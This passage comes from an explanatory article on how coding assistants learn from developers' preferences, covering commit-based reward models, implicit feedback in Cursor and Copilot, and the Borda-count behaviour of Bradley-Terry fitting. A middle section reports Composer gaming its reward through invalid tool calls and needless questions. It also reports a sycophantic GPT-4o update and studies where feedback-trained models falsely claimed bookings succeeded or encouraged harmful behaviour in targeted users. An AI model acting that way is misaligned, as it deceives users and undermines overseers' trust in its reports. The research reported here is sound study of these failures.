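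Training has two stages. The first uses more than 110,000 pairs to teach the model what generally makes an answer helpful, relevant and harmless. These pairs include code search results, votes on chatbot answers and highly rated answers from technical forums. The second stage uses more than 350,000 pairs of code in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. These cover five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability.

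A little over a third of the code pairs come from commits, which the researchers filtered more strictly than Liu and colleagues had. They kept only single-file changes that were never reverted and came from a merged pull request (a proposed change that the project accepted). Several language models then rated how much each change improved the code on the relevant criterion, and the researchers kept only changes with a clear purpose on which the models agreed.

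A commit doesn't come with a user's request, so a language model also had to write one, with instructions to make it equally likely to lead a developer to either version. Liu and colleagues found that a request's wording can affect which program a model chooses. In one security test, the original request asked for a "SHA1 hash", an outdated method, and at least one model chose the insecure program because that program followed the request. They rewrote the requests to favour neither program.

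About 77,000 of the remaining code pairs come from a code search dataset, with a relevant result preferred to a plausible but wrong one. A language model made another 55,000 by inserting bugs into existing answers. Others pair vulnerable code with a repaired version, or a slow contest program with one at least five times as efficient.

The criterion goes into a prompt that accompanies the request. In training, 65 percent of the examples name one criterion, 20 percent list all of them and 15 percent give none, so the model also learns to work without a specific criterion. Paul and colleagues fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry loss plus two extra terms. With every term written as a penalty, the loss for a pair is

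$$-\ln \sigma(r_c-r_r)\;-\;\lambda \ln p(y_c)\;+\;\mu\,(r_c+r_r)^2$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected code, and $p(y_c)$ is the probability that the model would itself write the preferred code. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weight of the extra terms. The second term keeps the model good at producing such code, which helps to prevent it from overfitting to the comparisons.

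The third term gives the scores the zero point that Bradley-Terry lacks. Bradley-Terry treats scores of 1.0 and 0.4 the same as 11.0 and 10.4, because both pairs differ by 0.6. The squared sum is 1.96 for the first pair but about 458 for the second, so training favours the smaller scores. For this difference, the penalty is zero when the scores are 0.3 and −0.3.

### Where Themis succeeds and fails

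To test their models, Paul and colleagues built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs covering the same criteria and languages. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which three of their models and two larger, general-purpose reward models scored the preferred code higher.

| Reward model | All pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32B | 91.8 | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |
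| Themis, 8B | 89.8 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis, 0.6B | 79.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Athene, 70B | 81.2 | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron, 70B | 78.4 | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |

The general-purpose models could usually tell correct code from buggy code but were much worse at judging its speed. Even the smallest Themis model was better than both at judging speed, memory use, readability and security, despite being more than 100 times smaller.

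Naming the criterion helped less than in CodeFavor. The 8B model scored 87.9 percent when trained without criteria, compared with 89.8 percent for the standard version. The two experiments are not quite comparable, because the CodeFavor models were trained with a criterion and then tested without one. A model trained only on readability pairs scored 71.1 percent on readability, compared with 86.1 percent for the model trained on all the pairs, so pairs about other properties apparently improved the readability score too.

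Paul and colleagues also trained a separate model for each criterion and merged them. The merged model scored 77.1 percent, more than 10 points below a single model trained on all the criteria together without naming them. They attribute this to Bradley-Terry, which doesn't fix the scale of a model's scores, so a difference of 2 between scores may be large for one model and small for another. Merging had slightly improved CodeFavor's classifiers, perhaps because they output one of two letters and have no such scale.

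The variety of languages also mattered. With the number of pairs fixed at 50,000, training on all eight languages gave 85.3 percent and training on Python alone gave 78.6 percent. The Python-only model did worst on C#, at 69.5 percent. A team that collects feedback mainly from Python developers should not expect its model to work equally well on other languages.

Most models had trouble judging partly correct programs. On pairs in which the better program passed more tests but still not all of them, Themis scored 89 percent with 32 billion parameters and 62 percent with 8 billion, though these figures are rough because there were only 37 such pairs. Aletheia-Adv, a test suite of correct and incorrect programs altered to mislead automatic judges, also fooled the models fairly often. The largest Themis model was right 81 to 83 percent of the time, and the smallest was close to guessing. This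 result is more relevant to training than the accuracy on ordinary pairs, because an assistant in training also produces code that exploits a reward model's weaknesses.

### Asking another model, or a website's users

Besides using commits, researchers can avoid asking developers by having a language model rate the answers. Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) did this in *CodeUltraFeedback* for 10,000 programming instructions, divided equally among instruction following, explanation, efficiency, readability and coding style. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 14, answered each instruction. GPT-3.5 then rated each answer from 1 to 5 and gave reasons.

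The ratings follow written guidelines, which themselves contain preferences. For readability, the top rating requires "clear, concise, and comprehensive" comments or documentation that make the code accessible to all users. In an example about a search algorithm, GPT-3.5 gave one answer the top rating because its comments explained every important stage. It called the code in another answer clear but gave that answer a 2 because the comments were minimal. Many of the experts in the study by Mokhova and colleagues would have made the opposite choice. The labels cannot show this disagreement because one judge applied one set of guidelines to every answer.

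Weyssow and colleagues checked the AI ratings against those of two of the researchers, who rated only 20 answers for each type of preference on a 10-point scale. Ratings up to two points apart counted as agreement, so a 7 matched a 9. On readability, GPT-3.5's kappa with the two researchers was 0.83 and 0.91, whereas GPT-4's was 0.48 and 0.43. Because the researchers and the models used the same guidelines, high agreement shows that GPT-3.5 applied them much as the researchers did, but it doesn't show that developers share the preferences in the guidelines.

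Votes on question-and-answer sites seem closer to a population's preference because they come from many people, but an answer's score doesn't show how much those people disagreed. The first training stage of Themis includes 12,139 pairs from technical forums on Stack Exchange, a network of such sites. In each pair, the preferred answer had a high score and the other was well written but had a low score. The score is the number of votes for an answer minus the number against it, so an answer with 60 votes for and 50 against gets the same score as one with 10 for and none against, though it is far more controversial.

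Age also distorts the scores. Suppose that in 2026, an answer from 2012 has 40 points and one from 2024 has 6. Both have gained about 3 points a year, so dividing by age nearly removes the difference. But that wouldn't show whether the older answer uses a function that the library has since dropped, and someone would have to run the code to check. The person who asked the question can also mark an answer as accepted, which records that it solved one person's problem at the time. A team that combines votes with acceptance has to decide how much weight to give the asker's judgment relative to everyone else's.

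The next table lists the main kinds of training pair discussed here and whose judgment each label records.

| Training pairs | Preferred output | Whose judgment the label records |
|---|---|---|
| CodeFavor, commits | Version after the change | One developer's, filtered by a language model |
| CodeFavor, revised drafts | The revision | A language model's, following the researchers' prompt |
| Themis, commits | Version after the change | A project's developers', filtered by several language models |
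| Themis, inserted bugs | Original answer | Nobody's, because the label follows from how the pair was made |
| Themis, contest programs compared on speed | Faster program | Nobody's, because the label comes from a measurement |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Answer with the higher rating | GPT-3.5's, following written guidelines |
| Stack Exchange | Answer with the higher score | The site's voters', added together |

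### From preferences to a better assistant

The simplest way to use a preference model is to have it rank several of the assistant's answers and show the developer the top-ranked one, which leaves the assistant unchanged. Paul and colleagues tested this kind of ranking on programming contest problems, with 40 solutions for each. The ten solutions that their largest model scored highest included a fully correct one about 98 percent of the time. But the correlation between its scores and the actual results was only about 0.5, so the full ranking was much less reliable than the 98 percent figure suggests.

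The assistant's makers can train it with the preference model, either by using the model's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning or by using the model to label new pairs for DPO. Yin and colleagues found that DPO is worth adding to supervised fine-tuning mainly for properties without a verifiable best answer. The assistant only needs to imitate the best possible answer if the training data contain it. When nobody knows the best answer, imitation can make the assistant only about as good as its examples, but it can also learn from comparisons which changes improve an answer. Yin and colleagues also proposed Adaptive Preference Optimization, which adjusts during training how strongly it promotes preferred answers and suppresses rejected ones, and encourages the assistant to explore answers that may be better than either.

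Weyssow and colleagues' experiment shows how much the apparent benefit can depend on the judge. They trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model, in up to two steps. For fine-tuning, they used about 100,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4. For DPO, they used the answers that GPT-3.5 rated highest and lowest for each of 9,500 CodeUltraFeedback instructions. Both judges then rated the results from 1 to 10, using the same GPT-4 answers for reference.

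| Judge | Original model | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.79 | 7.08 |
| GPT-4 | 4.72 | 5.84 | 5.08 | 5.85 |

DPO after fine-tuning added 1.25 points when GPT-3.5 was the judge and 0.01 when GPT-4 was. Fine-tuning itself added 0.37 points with GPT-3.5 as judge and 1.12 with GPT-4. Each judge scored the larger gain for the training step that used data it had produced or rated. The results cover one small model from 2024, and Weyssow and colleagues caution that the influence of the judge needs more study. The simplest explanation, though, is that the assistant learned the preferences of whichever model supplied its training data. It also improved at writing working code on a standard benchmark, so the training did more than change its style.

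### How well these models predict developers' choices

A commit shows that somebody preferred the new version of the code to the old one, in one project and at one time. The change may follow that project's style guide and be unwelcome elsewhere. Commit data also omit most cases where developers preferred the old version. If a project's maintainers always reject changes that add comments, those decisions never become training pairs, because the method starts from accepted changes. A model trained on such data can learn to recognise typical improvements and still be poor at predicting what developers choose.

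Only one of the results above tests this directly. CodePrefBench has 145 pairs with no conflict between the three developers who labelled them, and CodeFavor's eight main models (a classifier and a text-generating version of each of four base models) predicted between 60.7 and 69.0 percent of the developers' choices. They averaged 65.3 percent, 3.5 points above the 61.8 percent average of the four base models before training. The same training raised accuracy on correctness, efficiency and security by more, about 10 points.

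Even this modest gain is uncertain, because with only 145 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. One classifier scored 2.1 points lower after training, a difference of three pairs. The largest gain, from 58.6 to 69.0 percent, was a difference of 15 pairs.

Expecting 100 percent accuracy would also be unfair. Suppose developers shared a clear favourite in 29 percent of the original 309 pairs and chose at random in the rest. They would still be unanimous by chance on a quarter of the random pairs, so about 47 percent of all pairs would have no conflict, as in the actual study. But no model could predict more than about 81 percent of the unanimous choices on average. The true limit may be higher or lower. Liu and colleagues also point out that the two programs often had different strengths and that the developers' choice was only one of several reasonable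 ones.

CodeFavor's separate results for its two data sources suggest that the labels reflect human decisions to some extent. Averaged over the same four base models and two output types, training on commits gave 64.5 percent accuracy on developers' preferences, and training on twice as many AI revisions gave 62.1 percent. This difference is small and inconsistent, since commits did better in five of the eight comparisons, worse in two and equally well in one. Training on AI revisions gave higher accuracy on correctness.

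The evidence for Themis is less direct. Of the 1,499 benchmark pairs on readability, 1,371 come from commits that Paul and colleagues selected with the same method as their training data. They used different projects and later dates, so the models had not seen the benchmark code in training. But Themis may have learned which changes this method tends to select, which would give it an advantage over other reward models. Its 87.6 percent on readability therefore measures how well it recognises changes that a project accepted and several language models approved. The benchmark includes security pairs from CodePrefBench but not the 145 pairs on which developers stated their own preference. Running Themis on those pairs, and on the contested ones that CodePrefBench discarded, would show whether its larger and cleaner dataset has also brought it closer to developers' preferences.

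## Learning from the code developers accept and keep

Companies that run coding assistants have a far larger source of evidence about developers' preferences than commits or labelled pairs. Whenever a developer accepts a suggestion, deletes it or types something else, the product can record the choice at almost no cost. Preference inferred from behaviour is called implicit feedback. It comes from people doing their own work, but a developer may reject good code because it appeared at a bad moment, or keep bad code because nobody noticed the fault. Most of the public evidence on implicit feedback also comes from these companies, and outsiders can't check their figures.

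### A reward for every suggestion

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts the developer's next edit. The developer accepts a prediction by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how the company trains the model on developers' reactions to these predictions.

In the simplest version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

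$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance, $p$, is above 25 percent. Showing nothing earns zero, so a model that maximises its average reward will show only suggestions above that threshold. Rewards of $1-t$ for an accepted suggestion and $-t$ for a rejected one set the threshold at $t$. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also depends on the size of the suggestion and includes the option of jumping to another place in the code.

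With these two numbers, three rejected suggestions cancel out one accepted suggestion. A developer who finds an unwanted suggestion as annoying as a wanted one is useful would need a threshold of a 50 percent chance of acceptance, but a single reward applies the same threshold to everyone.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model chooses its actions with some randomness. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the model's weights, $\theta$, to raise the average reward:

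$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the developer's code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward and $J$ is the average reward. The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ points in the direction that makes the action more probable. An acceptance moves the weights in that direction, and a rejection moves them in the opposite direction a third as strongly. The developer's reaction supplies the reward directly, so this method doesn't need a reward model fitted to preference pairs.

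The formula averages over the current model's actions, so it needs data from that model rather than an older version. If the old version offered short and long completions equally often, and the current one offers long completions only a tenth of the time, the old logs contain five times too many long completions. Reweighting could correct the proportions, but the logs would still contain no reactions to suggestions that the old version never made. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions to it and updates the model again. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

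Training on developers' choices also requires a definition of rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open attempt to reproduce Cursor's method, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the developer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. Half the people who accepted the bottom completion in Copilot Arena took longer than about nine seconds, so this rule could easily count a developer who is still reading a suggestion as having rejected it. The RLinf team had too few real users for a test, so it used a language model's ratings instead. The average score of the team's small model rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but this shows improvement on the rating model's preferences rather than on developers' preferences.

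### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

Cursor reports that its new Tab model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28 percent higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes for the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if developers accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79. Developers benefit from getting about as much help with fewer interruptions. But the accept rate goes up whenever a model drops its weakest suggestions, even if the remaining ones are no better than before.

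GitHub's figures for a similar feature show much the same pattern. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes how GitHub trained the "next edit suggestions" in its Copilot assistant. The company compared each new release with the existing one in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users over the same period. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures, assuming that they are relative changes and that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

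| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by the user | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about the same |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

GitHub made the May release in response to developers who found the suggestions too frequent. Other developers had asked for a model that makes suggestions immediately and continuously. GitHub compares this disagreement to the one over tabs and spaces and concludes that there is "no universal preference". So far it has aimed for a default that suits most developers, with some settings for the rest, and it is exploring a version that adapts to how each developer responds.

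### Why finished code was not enough

GitHub first trained its next-edit model on internal pull requests. It performed worse than an ordinary language model. It tended not to change unfinished code or the line a developer was typing, and it often suggested nothing.

Pull requests contain the finished change but not the sequence of steps that led to it. They also omit abandoned attempts and include almost no examples of moments when the right action was to leave the code alone. The commits behind CodeFavor and Themis have the same gaps. These gaps matter less for those models, because they judge finished code, but they are serious for a model that has to decide whether to interrupt a developer halfway through a line.

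GitHub instead used editing sessions recorded from volunteers within the company. It found that a smaller, carefully selected set of edits produced better models than a larger, less selective one. Supervised fine-tuning on these sessions produced the first model that beat the untrained alternatives. But fine-tuning could not show the model what made a suggestion bad or make full use of the much larger supply of code with no recorded next edit.

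GitHub therefore added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model that grades proposed changes against written criteria, including how easy they are to read on the screen. Engineers revise these criteria as they find new kinds of unhelpful edit, so the rewards reflect GitHub's own view of a good suggestion. Developers outside the company influence the model mainly through their complaints and A/B tests. These tests can be hard to pass, and nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the May release over one summer, but GitHub uses them only to compare models it has already trained. Cursor, by contrast, uses its users' reactions directly as the training signal.

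### Code that stays in the file

A developer may accept a suggestion and rewrite it a minute later, so the code left in the file is better evidence of what the developer wanted than the acceptance. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a completion model on such code at Tencent, where more than 10,000 developers used the company's assistant each day.

Their system records the text just before and after the cursor when the editor requests a completion. It then tracks what the developer writes between them, by hand or with help, until the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text. A language model cuts the result down to one logical step, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. Fine-tuning on 50,000 of these examples teaches the model to write the developer's final version straight away. The final code shows what the developer wanted in place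 of a rejected suggestion, which a reward for acceptance can't do because a rejection shows only that the suggestion was unwanted.

The acceptance rate inside the company rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent over five months as the team improved this process. This compares earlier and later months, not randomly chosen groups, so changes in the users or their work may have contributed to the increase. Among users outside the company, the rate was 25.0 percent with the older model and 37.6 percent with the Echo version.

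When cleaning their data, Dong and colleagues removed some of the edits to which a language model assigned very low probability, because these often come from unusual behaviour such as pasting in a large block. A developer with a consistent but rare style could look just as improbable and so lose influence on a model of the whole population's preferences. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the code a developer leaves behind may be a quick workaround. The system follows each edit for minutes or hours, which is too short to see whether anyone later regrets it.

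Cursor extended its approach from single suggestions to Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor turns users' responses to the current version into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version before release.

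In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues report these company figures without baselines or margins of error. The shorter wait also makes the other two results harder to interpret, since users may have complained less partly because Composer answered faster.

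### Two rewards that backfired

Composer's training also produced two clear cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands with which the model reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so the model could avoid the negative reward for failing a task by making an invalid call. Composer learned to do this on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

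In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer was not penalized for code it had not written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions help when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and the editing rate would have dropped steeply without a correction. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, though Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula.

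The simple Tab reward is designed to have the same property. Showing no suggestion earns zero, so the model shows none when a suggestion would earn a negative reward on average. A developer who sees no autocomplete suggestion can keep typing, but one who has asked an agent to fix a bug is waiting for an edit. An agent's reward should therefore penalize needless questions rather than treat them as neutral.

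### Acceptance depends on the developer

The more acceptances depend on the individual developer, the weaker they are as evidence about the code. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects at one large technology company over six months. They looked for features that differed clearly between accepted and rejected suggestions, including the developer's and project's histories over the previous seven days.

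| Kind of feature | What accepted suggestions had | Examples that made no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's history | Higher past acceptance rate and count, longer gaps between suggestions, longer suggestions, longer generation times | How much the developer wrote by hand, how often they modified accepted code |
| Project's history | Higher past acceptance rate and count, less code before the cursor, longer generation times | Amount of commenting, length of suggestions |
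| Immediate context | Older version of the editor | Length of the suggestion, its similarity to the preceding code, time of day |

The company kept the language model's version confidential, so the editor's version served as a stand-in. The company attributes the lower acceptance in newer versions to the model's old training data and its poorer fit with newer libraries.

Jiang and colleagues then built a small neural network to predict, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. They trained it on the earliest 80 percent of the log and tested it on the rest. Developers accepted only about a tenth of the suggestions in the test, so predicting "reject" every time would have been right about 90 percent of the time. The network was right 97.3 percent of the time, while a large language model given the same information (86.4 percent) and the company's existing filter (57.4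 percent) both did worse than always predicting "reject". The network's results on accepted suggestions are better evidence for it than its overall accuracy. It identified 86 percent of the suggestions that developers accepted, and 86 percent of its predictions of acceptance were correct.

Eleven of the network's twelve inputs are averages or totals for the developer or the project, and the twelfth is the editor's version. None describes the suggestion itself, so the network would predict the same chance of acceptance for an excellent suggestion and a useless one if the same developer received them at the same moment. Its accuracy implies that acceptances cluster heavily in particular people, projects and periods. A preference model trained on raw acceptances may therefore learn the style of code that developers who readily accept suggestions happen to work on, rather than the style that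 developers prefer. Comparing suggestions shown to the same developer would reduce that risk.

Jiang and colleagues tested the network only on past data. In a live product, it would hide most suggestions from people who seldom accept them, so the company would collect little evidence of what those people might accept.

### How an event log weights developers

Training on a log of events gives more influence to developers who generate more of them. The following numbers are invented to show how much this can matter. A fifth of a product's developers produce 80 percent of the events, and they accept suggestions in a certain style 40 percent of the time. The other four fifths produce the remaining 20 percent of events and accept that style 5 percent of the time. Counting each event equally, the acceptance rate is

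$$0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.33$$

Counting each developer equally, it is

$$0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.12$$

With a threshold of 25 percent, the average reward for showing the style is +0.08 if every event has the same weight, so the model should show it. If every developer has the same weight, the average is −0.13 and the model should withhold it. A team that trains on its event log gives every event the same weight, whether or not anyone chose to do so.

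Counting events is reasonable if the aim is to provide as many useful suggestions as possible, since frequent users receive most suggestions. But it is a poor way to find out what a population of developers prefers. The team can give developers equal weight by dividing each event's weight by the number of events from that developer. This makes training noisier. In the example, one event from an infrequent user would count 16 times as much as one from a frequent user, so a few accidental key presses could have a large effect.

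Neither method gives any weight to people who are missing from the log. If a bank's contract or a developer's privacy setting keeps their code out of training, reweighting can't restore their choices. The model can learn their preferences only from other developers who work in similar ways.

The choice of weights matters much less if the code reveals which group a developer belongs to. Suppose the frequent users all write web interfaces and the others all write firmware. The model can then show the style in web files but not in firmware, which suits both groups and raises the average reward per event from 0.08 to 0.12. Both ways of counting lead to this solution.

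When the clues are weaker, some of the conflict remains. In the example, the model does better to show the style as long as the chance that an event comes from an infrequent user is below about 43 percent. Infrequent users produce 20 percent of events, so the model would withhold the style only if it saw a feature of the code that was at least three times as common in their events as in those of frequent users. If each developer counted equally, the model would withhold the style by default, and would show it only if it saw a feature more than five times as common among frequent users as among infrequent ones. When both groups work on similar files in the same project, there may be no such feature, and one group will get the default that suits the other.

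### When users approve of the wrong answer

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed when real users give the feedback, because people trying to get work done notice when they don't get what they need. Both of Composer's hacks fit this argument, since each left a user without the requested edit. The argument offers less reassurance about behaviour that users like, as two cases from outside programming show.

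OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree).

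Before the release, automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier account, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and added that one default could not suit every preference among 500 million weekly users. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

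This is a company's account of an update that changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already shown in a controlled experiment how such feedback can go wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained small models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot advised people tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the behaviour, while it behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

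In another of their experiments, which is closer to a coding agent's work, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users could not see the tool's output, and training on their ratings taught the model to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the lies stopped, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking. A coding agent could similarly earn approval by falsely reporting that tests had passed to a developer who does not check the output. All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers deliberately designed some of them to give exploitable feedback, so the results don't show how common the problem is among real people.

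Later work helps explain when a model targets particular users and when it changes its behaviour towards everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a dispute. For every 10 percentage points added to the share of validation-seekers in training, the model told people who were at fault that they were in the right 3 to 4 points more often. The rise was almost as large for people who asked to hear if they were wrong (about 11 points) as for those who made no request (about 13).

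When the users' goals were visible during training, the model instead mostly targeted validation-seekers, endorsing them at least 96 percent of the time whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with others. As in the example of frequent and infrequent users, the outcome depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. Telling them apart serves both groups better when they differ harmlessly in coding style, but if some developers approve of false reports of success, it concentrates the harm on those developers, and average satisfaction scores barely reflect it.

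Sycophancy has sources other than user approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it after each stage of training in three families of open models. Most of it was present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, these models learned from fixed preference datasets, not from a continuing stream of users' reactions. The theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) predicts that the learned reward favours agreement over correctness only when the labels have a particular bias, which is one reason results might vary.

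Warning users about a sycophantic assistant is unlikely to be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed how people saw the assistant but did little to reduce the effect of its advice.

Coding products can also run tests and security analysis, whose results do not depend on whether the user is pleased. The developers in CodePrefBench usually missed vulnerabilities, so acceptances alone would rarely penalise insecure code. The GPT-4o update is a warning about combining such checks with user feedback, because adding a reward for acceptance makes the existing rewards count for less. A check that previously kept unsafe code out may then be too weak to do so.

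## What a pooled reward model does with conflicting feedback

Labelled pairs, commits and votes all contain contradictory choices, which a pooled reward model has to turn into one score for each output. Under ideal conditions, a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks outputs in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that can put an answer first even when most developers prefer another one.

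### Three answers and 100 developers

Suppose a developer asks for code that downloads a file and tries again if the connection fails. Answer A is short and relies on an outside library. Answers B and C use only the standard library, and C is clumsier than B. Of 100 developers, 60 are happy to add the library and rank A over B over C. The other 40 avoid outside libraries and rank B over C over A. The request doesn't mention libraries, so nothing in the reward model's input shows which group a developer belongs to.

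An output's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. For A, this is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. The last column of the table gives the scores that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss when developers compare all three pairs equally often, with A's score set to zero.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda score | Fitted score |
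|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The pooled model ranks B first, although A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. It also predicts that about 58 percent of developers prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do. No set of scores can match all three pairwise results. To match A's win over C, A must score about 0.41 above C, and to match B's unanimous win over C, B must score as far above C as possible. Together these would put B far above A, but matching the direct comparison requires A to score about 0.41 above B. The fitted scores are a compromise between these gaps, and here they put A and B in the wrong order.

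A model that takes two outputs together as input, as CodeFavor's models do, could in principle learn all three percentages because it doesn't have to place the outputs on a single scale, but someone would still have to decide which answer the assistant should write.

Training would then amplify the small gap between A and B. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, as in the earlier example, the trained assistant would write B about 95 percent of the time.

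### Why the scores follow Borda

The example is an instance of a general theorem about one request with a fixed set of outputs. If developers compare every pair of outputs equally often, there is enough data to know the true proportions, and training can set each output's score freely, then the fitted scores rank the outputs in the order of their Borda scores.

The proof needs only a little calculus. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of developers who prefer $y$ to $z$. The average loss on this pair is

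$$-P(y \succ z)\ln\sigma(r_y-r_z)-\big(1-P(y \succ z)\big)\ln\sigma(r_z-r_y)$$

Raising $r_y$ slightly changes this loss at the rate $\sigma(r_y-r_z)-P(y \succ z)$, which is the predicted share minus the actual share. When the total loss is at its minimum, these rates must cancel out over all the pairs that include $y$, so

$$\sum_{z \neq y}\sigma(r_y-r_z)=\sum_{z \neq y}P(y \succ z)$$

The fitted model therefore gives every output the right average win rate, even when it is wrong about individual pairs. In the example, it predicts that B wins 58 percent of comparisons with A and 82 percent with C. These average 70 percent, the same as the actual rates of 40 and 100 percent.

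The right-hand side is $y$'s Borda score multiplied by the number of alternatives. To compare different outputs, add one half to each side, as if $y$ had also tied with itself. The left-hand side is then $f(r_y)$, where

$$f(t)=\sum_{\text{all } z}\sigma(t-r_z)$$

This function is the same for every output and increases with $t$, so one output has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score, which completes the proof.

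If everyone prefers one output to all the others, no best set of scores exists, because raising that output's score always lowers the loss a little more. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty on squared scores. The penalty adds a term to the left-hand side that also increases with $r_y$, so the scores still rank outputs by Borda count.

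The mathematics is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for average win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, and several others restated it later. These early authors assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda's rule in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to preference training.

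Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the theorem applies to any "hidden context", their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes people's mistakes, situations and tastes, which the loss treats in the same way. The theorem also applies to DPO, which uses the same loss.

### The case for A and the case for B

A is the first choice of 60 developers and the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other output in a head-to-head comparison. An assistant that writes B gives most of its users an answer they like less than A. B leads only because the sample includes C, which nobody wants to use. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40.

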